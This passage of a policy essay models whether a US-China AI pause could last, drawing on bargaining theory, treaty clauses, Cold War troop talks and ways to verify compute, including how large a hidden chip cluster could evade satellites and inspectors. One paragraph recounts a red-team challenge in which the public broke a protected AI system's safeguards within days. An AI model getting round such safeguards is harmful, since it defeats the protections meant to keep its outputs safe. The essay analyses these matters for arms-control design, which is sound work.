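Friedman's claim that the terms one government needs will repel the other depends on what each government believes, and a small model with invented numbers can test it. In the model, a country gets 100 points for winning the race, 60 for a tie, 10 for losing and 0 for a catastrophe that ruins everyone. If both governments think the United States has an 80 percent chance of winning, and no catastrophe happens, the race is worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 10 = 82 points to the United States and 28 to China.

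Let *p* be the risk that a race ends in catastrophe. Suppose a deal cuts this risk to 0.3*p*, which is close to Kokotajlo's view that Plan A would reduce the danger from over half to about 15 percent. The United States should then prefer a tie once *p* exceeds 34 percent, the point at which 60(1 − 0.3*p*) becomes larger than 82(1 − *p*). China should sign whatever the risk, because even if AI is perfectly safe, it gets 60 points from a tie and only 28 from a race. The table repeats the calculation for other terms and beliefs.

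| Terms | Beliefs | United States signs if *p* exceeds | China signs if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie (60 points each) | Both expect the United States to win a race | 34% | Signs at any risk |
| Tie | Each expects to win the race itself | 34% | 34% |
| Tie | Both expect the United States to win; each sees a 25% chance that the other cheats and wins | 51% | Signs at any risk |
| United States keeps part of its lead (75 points to China's 40) | Both expect the United States to win | 12% | Signs at any risk |
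| United States keeps part of its lead | China expects even odds | 12% | 35% |

So terms that are better than both alternatives can exist. If both governments agree that China is losing, a deal that leaves the United States somewhat ahead is better for both, even if the risk is not far above the 10 percent that many experts give. Friedman is right if China rates its own chances highly, because Beijing would then want a deal close to a tie, which would appeal to Washington only if it thought a race was very dangerous. Whether a deal is possible therefore depends as much on how China sees its prospects as on how anyone sees the risk.

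In this model, a threat to throttle works by lowering China's estimate of its chances, but it also makes the race look better to the United States. If throttling raised the American chance of winning from 80 to 95 percent, Washington would prefer a tie only if *p* exceeded 46 percent, so a government that believed strongly in its threat might prefer to carry it out. Dodge and Hochberg take roughly that position. The fear of cheating also has more effect if leaders consider defeat worse than catastrophe, a view that the Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* identifies as the cause of races that continue at a high risk of disaster. If losing scores −50 points instead of 10, the American threshold in the third row rises from 51 to 62 percent.

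The value of winning depends on how fast AI progresses. If AI improves slowly, a lead of seven months never becomes decisive. If the winner then gets 70 points and the loser 50, the United States should accept a tie once *p* exceeds 12.5 percent, because it has little to give up. But people who expect slow progress usually expect less danger too, and they may put *p* below even that. People who expect a sudden surge have the strongest reasons both to stop and to want to win.

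Any deal also has to be better for the United States than slowing down alone. Suppose slowing alone halved the risk and cut the American chance of winning to 70 percent. The United States would then prefer slowing alone to a race once *p* passed 20 percent, and would prefer a tie to slowing alone only once *p* passed 70 percent. It would prefer a deal that preserved part of its lead to slowing alone at any level of risk. China would also prefer that deal to its alternative, though only by a few points, as long as it still thought its chance of winning was only 30 percent. Kokotajlo now wants the United States to regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. If that happens, the strongest evidence about China's alternative will be how fast Chinese models improve while American progress slows.

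## Testing whether a balance lasts

A deal that is better than both countries' alternatives when they sign may be worse than one country's alternative two years later. Chips accumulate, methods improve and governments change, and whichever country gains from these changes will be tempted to ask for more or to leave. Both countries know this from the start, and because neither government can bind its future self, neither can fully rely on the other's promises. Political scientists call this the commitment problem.

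### Promises between rivals whose strength is changing

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why rational governments ever fight, since war is costly and some settlement should always suit both sides better. One of his answers is that neither side can trust the other to keep the settlement. He imagines two gunslingers in a place without a sheriff. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight. They may fight anyway, because neither can credibly promise not to shoot. Tit-for-tat, which won Axelrod's tournaments, does not help them, because whoever is killed first cannot retaliate.

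A state that is growing stronger has a similar problem. It may want to promise not to use its future strength to demand more, but nobody can hold it to that promise. A declining rival may therefore prefer to fight while it still can. According to Fearon, it does this because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it expects no attack. In 1914 German leaders worried about the growth of Russian military power. A Russian promise to limit its demands on Austria in the Balkans would have been worthless, because a stronger Russia would have pushed harder there whatever it had originally intended.

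Without an agreement on AI, the declining country could be China, because a lead in AI can grow over time. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that better systems speed up the development of still better ones. Under a deal like Plan A, which raises China's share of the world's compute, the declining country could be the United States.

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) worked out how large a shift in power has to be to cause a fight. Suppose fighting destroys a share *d* of what is at stake, and the rising state's chance of winning is about to increase by *s*. A patient declining state prefers to fight at once if *s*(1 − *d*) > *d*. The shift therefore has to exceed about 11 percentage points if fighting destroys 10 percent of the stakes, and 25 points if it destroys 20 percent.

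Powell found the same logic in models of coups and civil wars, so it is reasonable to try it on AI. Here the equivalent of fighting is a breakout, a secret or open departure from the agreed limits to gain a decisive advantage. *d* becomes the chance that the resulting race ends in catastrophe. If *d* is 50 percent or more, no shift in power is large enough to make a breakout worthwhile. Governments that share Kokotajlo's view of the danger could therefore keep a deal through large shifts in power, while governments that put the risk at 10 percent might abandon it over a small shift.

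*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could reassure rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It gives two reasons why AI makes such promises harder to believe. A penalty for breaking the promise that looks large today may be trivial to a country that AI has made much richer. The officials who made the promise may also have left office, or may think differently once they have overwhelming power. However, the promise may only have to hold until the rival catches up.

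Some theorists are more hopeful. Fearon notes that a rising state can gain by giving away some of the sources of its new strength, since this removes its rival's reason to attack. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) showed, in a model where both sides are fully informed, that shifts in power never lead to war if the countries can negotiate over what makes them powerful. According to Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, Debs and Monteiro found that a state that can see a rival's military build-up before it takes effect can deter it, so the shift never happens. For AI, these results support limits on chips that the parties can renegotiate, and measures to make new data centres visible.

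Transfers of power work best in small steps. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands to the Soviet Union, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more. In the models Powell reviews, a series of concessions need not end in war if each one changes the balance only slightly, but a sudden large change can cause war. If the United States compensated China for accepting a lower compute limit, delivering chips in yearly instalments would be safer than handing over the weights of a frontier model at once.

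### How long the follower needs to catch up

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, from November 2026, Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates how long two unequal countries could sustain a pause in frontier AI development.

Gan measures capability on a scale from 0, where AI automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. *G* is the gap between the leader and the follower on this scale. Each month, the follower's own research adds *a* to its capability, and learning from the leader closes a share *δ* of the gap. The follower therefore advances by *a* + *δG* per month.

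If the leader stops, the gap shrinks and the follower has less and less to learn from it. Eventually almost all its progress comes from its own research. The time it needs to draw level is

*T*\* = ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) / *δ*

where *G* is the gap on the day the leader stops and ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose that gap is 100 units. Each month the follower closes 13.2 percent of the remaining gap by learning and adds 3.4 units by its own research. It starts at 16.6 units a month, which would close the gap in six months, the same as its capability lag. But it slows down as the gap narrows, so after six months it still has 31 units to go. Those take another six months, so a six-month lag gives the leader 12 months of safety.

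The 12-month catch-up time is an assumption. Gan took it from the AI Futures Project, which put the lag at four to eight months and the catch-up time at about a year, and he chose *a* and *δ* to fit. With a six-month lag, catching up in 12 months requires that about 80 percent of the follower's initial progress come from learning from the leader. The share would be 94 percent with a four-month lag and 58 percent with an eight-month lag. Nobody has measured this share directly. A follower that relied less on the leader would catch up sooner.

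Gan's full model also lets research accelerate as models improve. In that version, the follower takes 12 months to catch up. Halving the rate at which it learns from the leader, for example through better defences against distillation, lengthens this to 14.9 months. Cutting the speed of its own research by a quarter, for example through tighter chip controls, lengthens it to 13.5 months.

### Why the time shrinks during a pause

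Now suppose that both countries stop capability research and comply. The gap between their models stays the same, but Gan assumes that they keep installing chips and that compute doubles every six months. In his model, doubling the pace of research takes four times the compute, so the potential pace doubles every year. A secret programme that starts in month 12 begins with the same models as one that starts on the first day, but it has more chips, so it reaches the leader's frozen level in 8.6 months instead of 12.

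The response window is the time a compliant party has to discover a breakout and respond before it loses its advantage. Gan sets it equal to the follower's catch-up time, minus any delay in restarting the leader's programme. If inspectors need ten months to find a secret programme, they are fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later. Benchmark scores would not show that the window had shrunk, because neither country's declared models would have improved.

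### What it costs to deter a breakout

Gan then asks whether both countries would pay for enough monitoring to deter a breakout. Each country faces four possible outcomes. He gives survival a value of 1 and full control over the future a value of 4, so a country that survives and shares control equally gets 3. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if neither country advances, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

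| Symbol | Outcome for the country | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *C* | Both pause | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 |
| *T* | It breaks out and the other does not answer in time | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2 |
| *R* | Both race | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0 |
| *S* | It keeps pausing while the other advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6 |

Without monitoring this is a prisoner's dilemma: both countries advance and end up with 1.0 instead of 2.5.

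Let *m* be the average number of findings a month that inspectors would make if a country were cheating, and *w* the response window in months. The chance that they find nothing in time is e^(−*mw*). A cheat that escapes detection gets *T*. A cheat that inspectors catch gets *R*, because the other country restarts and both race. This threat is believable because racing, at 1.0, is better than continuing to wait, at 0.6. Cheating does not pay if

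*m* ≥ *ξ*/*w*, where *ξ* = ln[(*T* − *R*)/(*C* − *R*)]

*ξ* measures how tempting a breakout is. In the example it is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. With the initial window of 12 months, *m* has to be at least 0.032, which means at least one finding every 31 months on average.

Monitoring also has to be cheap enough for both countries to accept. If *η* is what each country pays per unit of *m*, neither will agree to more than

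*m* ≤ (*C* − *R*)/*η*

Gan sets *η* at 27, so the most they will accept is 1.5/27, or 0.0556 findings a month. Both conditions can hold only while the response window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. Catch-up time falls to that level in month 18.9, and after that one or both countries would rather race than accept the monitoring.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings a month needed | Value of cooperating after paying for monitoring |
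|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The race is worth 1.0, so by month 24 cooperation has become the worse choice.

At the start of the pause in this example, monitoring has only a 32 percent chance of catching a cheat in time. That is enough to make cheating unprofitable on average, but a government that worries about its survival may want better odds. Even a 50 percent chance would cost each country 1.56, slightly more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating, and a 90 percent chance would cost more than three times that gain. So Gan's pause could not begin if legislators demanded near-certain detection, unless monitoring were much cheaper than he assumes. Even when both conditions hold, cooperation is possible but not guaranteed, because racing is still a stable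 outcome if each country expects the other to race.

### How inequality changes the date

The table below gives the last month in which the pause is still worth keeping for both countries, under various changes to the example.

| Change to the example | Last month |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Follower gets 39 percent of its initial progress from its own research, instead of 19 | 8.0 |
| Follower gets 59 percent of its initial progress from its own research | 2.5 |
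| Follower is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader and learns nothing from it | Never |
| Countries have equal capability and compute, and a six-month lead is decisive | Never |
| Countries have equal capability and compute, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| Leader expects 55 percent of control in a race | 10.8 |
| Leader expects 60 percent of control in a race | 2.9 |
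| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries verifiably do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |

More equal compute shortens the agreement because a follower that depends on its own research does not slow down as it approaches the leader. With the leader's compute, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Equal capability makes an agreement harder still. A country that cheats is ahead from the first day, so the agreement can work only if a small lead is not decisive.

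The agreement also ends sooner if the leader expects to do better in a race. If the leader expects 55 percent of control, the follower can expect only 45 percent. Racing and cooperating are then both worth less to the follower, but a successful breakout is still worth 3.2. The follower's temptation, *ξ*, rises from 0.383 to 0.48, and the critical window rises from 6.89 months to 8.94. If the leader expected 80 percent, the American chance of winning assumed in the last section's points model, the critical window would be about 22 months, so the pause could never start.

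The effect of inequality is therefore ambiguous. A wide gap gives the leader more time to react, but it also gives the follower less to lose by cheating. Gan varies these two factors separately and does not estimate how a change in one would affect the other. In the points model, a Chinese government that thinks it is losing will sign almost anything, but in Gan's model the same government would be the most tempted to cheat afterwards.

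Terms that make cooperation more valuable can lengthen the agreement. In Gan's simulation, the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month pause falls by about a third if the follower has to match the leader's safety research and inspectors can verify it. When he applies that reduction to the 10 percent risk in the game, *C* rises to 2.6, the critical window falls to 5.44 months and the last date moves to month 25.5. This gain would remain even if the cost of monitoring rose by up to 27 percent. Direct payments to the follower should work similarly if it would lose them by cheating.

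### How far to trust the dates

The dates depend on values that Gan chose for illustration. No evidence supports setting control at 4 and survival at 1, or the cost of monitoring at 27. The direction of the changes in the table is more reliable than the exact months.

Gan's cost of monitoring also includes the resources that inspections use but not the secrets they might reveal, although he cites work by the political scientists Coe and Vaynman arguing that this risk is why arms control is so rare. If inspectors in American data centres could learn how American AI models work, the cost to Washington would be higher than his model allows, perhaps high enough to rule out a pause.

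Gan makes the more basic assumption that the leader loses its strategic position as soon as the follower passes its frozen frontier. In his own calibration, even if the follower breaks out on the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months, the leader still reaches the top of the scale first, in month 39.6, because its research is much faster once it restarts. If what matters is who first builds AI that surpasses human scientists, the leader has little to fear from such a breakout. Gan's dates apply only if being ahead for a while is valuable in itself, for example because a country could use its better models for cyberattacks. He also simply assumes that the follower has 12 months to answer a breakout by the leader. If that window shrinks as compute grows, the last date can fall to month 12.4.

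The game's risks are also much milder than those in the AI Futures Project's scenario, on which Gan based the rest of the model. In that scenario, a race ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time, compared with 2.3 percent for a 36-month pause. At those odds, a leader that discovered cheating would rather keep waiting than join a race, so its threat to restart would not be credible. The threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months, when safety research has lowered the risk of a race enough. By month 10.4, monitoring has become too expensive, so the workable period shrinks from almost 19 months to about four.

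Lower risk does not help either. In a version where a race ends in catastrophe 28 percent of the time, the threat to retaliate is believable from the start, but cooperation is worth so little that the agreement lasts only until month 0.1. Neither country wants to retaliate if AI is very dangerous, or to pay for inspections if it is fairly safe. Cheaper monitoring would ease the second problem more than the first.

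Gan also leaves out renegotiation, which could make cooperation easier, and false alarms, which could make it harder. He assumes that compute grows at a fixed rate, although an agreement could limit that growth. In his equations, the window shrinks only because compute grows, so a freeze on new chips in both countries would keep it constant. Forethought's ban on new data centres and chip factories would therefore last longer than a pause in research alone, although better software would still shorten the window.

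### Clauses to look for

A treaty that lasts for years needs ways to respond when the balance shifts. An evaluator should look for clauses on reviews, limits, expiry, withdrawal and relaxation, and check whether they work fast enough.

A treaty review is useful only if it happens before the response window becomes too short and can lead to changes. In Gan's baseline, inspectors need to be able to make about two-thirds more findings a month at month 18 than at the start. A treaty that fixed the number of inspections at what was needed on the first day would be too weak almost immediately. The parties could either write a rising schedule into the text or let a review raise the number. Reviews should also cover the growth of each country's compute, since reviewing the models alone would show no change.

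A fixed limit on training compute becomes looser as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds every year. Qwen3-Max used 15 times the compute their limit allows, but if the trend continued, a developer could train an equivalent model within the limit after about two and a half years. To hold the achievable capability constant, the parties would have to cut the limit by two-thirds every year.

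Such a formula would not work for sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of progress at once. An agreement that, unlike theirs, leaves research unrestricted needs a way to call an emergency review after a breakthrough and a rule for which limit applies until the parties agree on a new one.

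An end date limits how long either party is exposed. In Gan's 36-month pause, a follower that broke out after month 31.8 would not catch up before the leader restarted on schedule. But Finke points out that developers who expect the limits to end will prepare to expand, and that companies will know exactly when to lobby. An evaluator should therefore ask what the parties may build in the final months. If one country could fill new data centres with chips in that time, the balance just after expiry might be very different from the one the treaty preserved.

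A treaty with no exit clause can still be hard to leave. Finke quotes the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which a party generally cannot withdraw from such a treaty unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. A fundamental change of circumstances can justify leaving, but only under strict conditions. Finke thinks an outside state gaining a realistic chance to overtake the signatories might meet them.

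Finke recommends letting a party withdraw on four months' notice after extraordinary events. He imagines a state outside the agreement that obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so signatories that gave notice when construction began could resume training by the time the outsider was ready. Two legal scholars analysed 86 international agreements and found that 28 percent had notice periods shorter than four months. The Washington naval treaty required two years' notice, the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) six months, and its successor, New START, three months.

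Finke's notice period is meant for a threat from outside the agreement, and he warns that it assumes construction will not get faster. It would be a bad rule for responding to cheating by another signatory. If the leader discovered a secret Chinese programme and had to give four months' notice before restarting, the delay would shorten its response window. By Gan's figures, the agreement would last only until about month four instead of month 18.9. So a treaty needs a separate clause that lets a party suspend its obligations soon after inspectors confirm a serious breach, and a procedure for confirming it quickly.

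Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outside state could develop frontier AI. He points to disputes over withdrawals from other treaties, such as North Korea's from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which many states do not recognise. This advice is less convincing for parties of unequal capability. Finke himself argues that a treaty is more likely to be violated if it restricts its members too much, and it takes little restriction to reach that point if only reputation holds them to it. A government whose position is deteriorating has more reason to cheat in secret if the treaty does not let it leave openly, and secret cheating would give its rival no warning.

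Finke distinguishes a relaxation condition, which triggers a higher limit, from a termination condition, which ends the agreement. He reviewed major treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer and found none with specific criteria for when its purpose would be fulfilled. The treaties mainly regulate how a dissatisfied state can leave. For AI, he judges possible conditions by how accurately they track the danger, how easily everyone can verify them, how much sovereignty they leave to the parties and whether they have a successful precedent.

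A fixed date is easy to verify and has good precedents, but it doesn't depend on whether AI has become safe. A period without AI accidents is also easy to verify, but someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an accident on purpose. Progress in safety research is the most accurate condition, but it is hard to define. Finke describes an experiment in which paid testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened a later version of the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. If passing the first test had been the condition, the parties would have raised the limit too early.

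Unequal parties will also disagree about when to relax the limits. The country with more compute gains more from a higher limit, so the other has a reason to claim that the conditions for raising it have not been met. If both must agree, either can block a change. An expert council could decide instead, but a government may not accept its judgement. Finke raises a similar concern about making a joint global AI project a condition for ending the limits, because a state whose participation is required can keep the limits in force by refusing.

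Finke proposes agreeing on limits now and on the conditions for relaxing them later. The signatories would accept the limits for five years and set up an organisation to propose the conditions. If they could not agree on these by the end of that period, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it lapse. He models this on the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which mainly committed its members to research and led to the binding Montreal Protocol two years later. His limits, however, would apply from the start, because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thins.

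Five years is longer than any of the periods in the table of Gan's results. The comparison is loose, since Finke considers a compute limit, under which models would keep improving, while Gan considers a complete stop. But if compute and software grow as fast as Gan and Scher and colleagues assume, the balance in the fifth year will be very different from the balance when the parties signed. A five-year term would be easier to defend if the parties reviewed the agreement at least once a year and could then increase inspections, lower the compute limit or bring the end date forward.

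## Verifying compliance and verifying balance

Frequent reviews and a rising number of inspections help only if inspectors can measure what the agreement covers. Verifying compliance means checking that a party keeps an obligation, for example that it trains no model above a compute limit. Verifying balance is much harder because it means checking a total or a ratio, for example how much compute each country holds.

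The INF Treaty shows how simple verifying compliance can be. It banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. According to Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, inspectors told the two apart with equipment that measured neutrons from the warheads. One reading that didn't match the SS-25 would have revealed a banned missile, and inspectors did not need to know how many missiles the Soviet Union owned. Fujimoto and Benz point out that no such instrument exists for AI, because nobody can examine a model and prove to every expert's satisfaction what harm it could do. Limits on compute avoid this problem by restricting something inspectors can measure.

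To verify a balance, inspectors need a baseline declaration (a party's statement of what it holds when the agreement starts) and a way to find anything the party left out. If they visit 40 declared data centres and find each one exactly as described, they still can't tell from those visits whether the party has others it didn't declare.

### The troop talks in Vienna

NATO and the Warsaw Pact negotiated for 15 years without agreeing on a baseline. Their talks on reducing troops in Central Europe (the two Germanies, the Benelux countries, Poland and Czechoslovakia) opened in Vienna in October 1973. NATO called the subject "mutual and balanced force reductions". The Soviet delegation objected to "balanced" because it implied that the East had more troops and should cut more. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Mutual Balance Force Reduction in Europe*, the Soviet delegation insisted on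 "equal security" and proposed a conference title without the disputed word.

*Negotiating European Security* (Brady, 1981) describes how each side's proposal followed from its view of the starting point. NATO wanted each alliance to reduce to 700,000 ground troops. The East said that the two were already equal and proposed that each cut about 17 percent. The two proposals would have had similar results if the East was right, but if it had more troops, as NATO believed, equal percentage cuts would have preserved its lead.

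In November 1973 NATO put Eastern ground forces at 925,000 and its own at 777,000. The East gave no figures until June 1976, when it declared 805,000. NATO's updated estimate was more than 150,000 higher. To reach an equal ceiling of 700,000, the East would have had to cut 105,000 troops by its own count and more than 260,000 by NATO's. NATO would have had to cut about 91,000. The equal ceiling therefore meant similar cuts for both alliances by the Eastern count, but almost three times as many for the East by NATO's.

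NATO's numbers were uncertain too. *MBFR, September 1973–January 1977*, a collection of American diplomatic documents, includes a memorandum sent to Henry Kissinger three months before the talks opened, in which two officials wrote that the data was "turning to jelly". The CIA had just reported 70,000, and possibly 120,000, more Soviet ground troops than the Americans had assumed in their planning.

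Brady thinks that different counting rules may explain the gap. NATO counted everyone in an army uniform, while the East counted everyone who did a job that ground forces normally do. NATO asked for figures for each division so it could find the source of the difference. The East replied that NATO was using the issue to learn how Eastern armies were organised, and NATO could not guarantee that the extra detail would settle the matter. Both sides updated their figures in 1980, but the gap was still about 150,000.

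In June 1978 the East accepted the ceiling of 700,000, on condition that NATO accept the Eastern data. The two alliances therefore agreed that they should be equal, but the talks ended in February 1989 without a treaty.

By then the Soviet government had changed its mind about secrecy. *Summary of Discussion among Defense Ministers at the Political Consultative Committee* records the Soviet defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, arguing at a Warsaw Pact meeting in July 1988 for truthful figures because the enemy already knew the real ones. The Pact published its numbers in January 1989. The Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Reveals Troop Strength Data* quotes the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, saying in a speech that month that "figures should not become an obstacle to politics". The numbers still differed from NATO's, but in the Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Data on Conventional Forces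 May Ease Talks* an American official called them "in the right ballpark". New talks opened in March 1989 and led to the CFE treaty in 20 months. The treaty limited weapons instead of soldiers, and people argue less about what counts as a tank than about what counts as a soldier.

### What an uncertain baseline does to a ratio

In the two-state example, A has 100 units of compute and B has 15. Suppose that A's total is certain but B's declared 15 could be anything from 12 to 20, because some of its chips perform below their rating and others may be in undeclared buildings. The true ratio then lies between 8.3 to 1 and 5 to 1, and inspectors cannot enforce a clause that fixes it at 6.7 to 1 more precisely than that range. If B really has 12 units, it could add eight more, two-thirds of its stock, and still be within the range that inspectors originally thought possible.

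A one-unit error in B's smaller total changes the ratio by over 0.4, while the same error in A's total changes it by less than 0.07. Under a ratio clause, inspectors therefore have to examine the follower most closely, even if the agreement gives both states identical duties.

The real uncertainty about China is wider than in the example. ChinaTalk estimates 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

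| Source of China's compute | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |

Suppose the United States has 14 million chips, or 70 percent of the roughly 20 million sold worldwide. The American advantage would be 5 to 1 at the central estimate, with a range from 2.9 to 1 to 7.8 to 1. This calculation may count some of the rented chips twice, because some are probably in American-owned data centres.

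A Chinese declaration would reduce the uncertainty only if Washington believed it. When prosecutors revealed a plot by executives of the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China, ChinaTalk's estimate for smuggling in 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites evidence from indictments and investigative reporting of nearly 300,000 diverted or missing chips. More than half of its central estimate of 660,000 is therefore an allowance for undocumented smuggling. Companies that rent chips to Chinese customers know more about China's compute, but when ChinaTalk asked the four big American cloud providers what share of their compute serves companies based in China, none would answer. American companies thus hold part of the information needed for China's baseline, and Washington could require them to report it before any treaty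 exists.

Counting rules can change a country's compute total even more than hidden chips can. The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) compares an official Chinese total of 1,882 exaflops with the country's total on the Top500 list of supercomputers, which is over 6,000 times smaller. The list covers only machines whose owners submit results, and it measures high-precision arithmetic that AI does not need, so the difference is not evidence of hidden chips. But if two countries declared their compute using these different methods, the ratio between their totals would be meaningless. A declaration therefore has to specify which chips count and at what numerical precision their performance is measured.

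### Checking declared chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) breaks verification into questions that apply to both compliance and balance. For declared work, inspectors have to confirm that the developer did what it says and that the models and data meet the rules. For undeclared work, they have to show that known data centres did only declared work, and that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. Verifying a rule about training requires conclusive answers to all of these questions. Verifying a ratio of compute requires only a count of the known chips and a search for hidden ones, but the result then depends almost entirely on the search.

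Inspectors can count chips without new technology. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think governments could immediately start sending inspectors to data centres to count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable" but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot run continuously. Chips could also show where they are by how quickly they answer servers in known places, but anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its answers.

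Seeing what the chips do is harder. One approach is for a data centre to account for how its chips are used. Ten thousand H100s provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. At a third of their rated speed, a realistic rate for large training runs, a run of 10²⁴ operations (the limit in MIRI's draft treaty) takes about 830,000 chip-hours. If inspectors can confirm what the chips were doing for 89 percent of the month, the remaining hours are too few to reach the limit. But a developer could spread the run over six months, and the data centre would then have to account for more than 98 percent of its chip-hours.

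Inspectors can check the records by re-running a random sample of the declared work and comparing the results. If 1 percent of the recorded jobs are false, a sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one, however many million jobs there are. If only 0.1 percent are false, the chance falls to 26 percent. The machine that repeats the work handles the developer's code and perhaps its model, so both countries have to trust it, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes recording the evidence with network taps, which copy the data passing through a cable, and re-running random samples on several different machines that are cut off from any network.

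Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that tapping a data centre's connections to the outside world would cost less than 0.01 percent of what the site cost. Traffic between the chips inside is much heavier, and operators would probably have to introduce taps there in stages.

Electricity use gives another clue, because training and everyday use of a model draw power in different patterns. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) examines whether these patterns can confirm declared work, using measurements from an Nvidia H200 that include training disguised as everyday use. Scher and Thiergart expected the method to work poorly against a government that disguises its work, unless inspectors could briefly see the code and learn what each kind of work looks like.

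Restricting the connections between groups of chips may be a more promising approach. A group of 128 chips could have fast links inside it and only a slow link to the outside. The slow link could easily carry text, but it would hinder training a large model across groups, because the chips would have to exchange updates constantly. At 10 megabytes a second, one full update for a model with a trillion parameters of one byte each takes about 28 hours to send. Inspectors would not have to read any code. The weakness is that researchers keep finding ways to train models with less communication.

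The remaining methods rely on people. Whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and espionage can expose any kind of violation, including a hidden data centre. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes simple and ready to use, but how well the programmes work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

### Finding what a party left out

None of the methods for monitoring chips can find a chip in an unknown location. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which describes a device for recording a data centre's traffic, excludes undeclared compute from its scope. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals for enforcing AI agreements and find that most of the attention goes to controlling known facilities. They expect the search for hidden facilities to fail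 first.

Epoch AI has used public records to trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the rest is traceable too, which would put a rough upper limit of about a million chips on the largest hidden cluster. Knowing who owns a chip is not the same as knowing which building it is in, and Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres, which covers only large sites, accounts for 15 percent of the chips.

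Analysts find large data centres in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs tall cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of proportion to the small building. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling units as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 fit in a 12-metre container. In one test, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Electricity records can also mislead, because paper mills and cryptocurrency mines draw steady power too.

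Whether a small hidden site matters depends on the limit. This table shows how long hidden H100s would take to complete a training run at a third of their rated speed.

| Hidden chips | 10²⁴ operations (MIRI's limit) | 10²⁶ operations | 5 × 10²⁶ operations (Grok 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | About a year | 95 years | 475 years |
| 1,000 | 5 weeks | 10 years | 48 years |
| 10,000 | 3 to 4 days | About a year | 5 years |
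| 100,000 | 8 hours | 5 weeks | 6 months |

A strict limit is harder to verify than a loose one. Under MIRI's limit, a site that looks like a supermarket from above could break the treaty in five weeks. Under a limit of 10²⁶, the same site would need ten years, and inspectors could concentrate on sites that satellites can find.

These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide anything. If a government is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the upper end would be difficult to hide. They also warn that their 10,000-chip threshold comes from a single study and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

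Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than searching for buildings, partly because several small sites can increasingly train one model together. New chips are easy to track because TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced ones, three companies make the fast memory they use, and only ASML makes the machines that print them. If governments tracked every chip from the factory, the hidden stock would stop growing, and they would need to search only for chips sold before the agreement.

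### How ready the tools are

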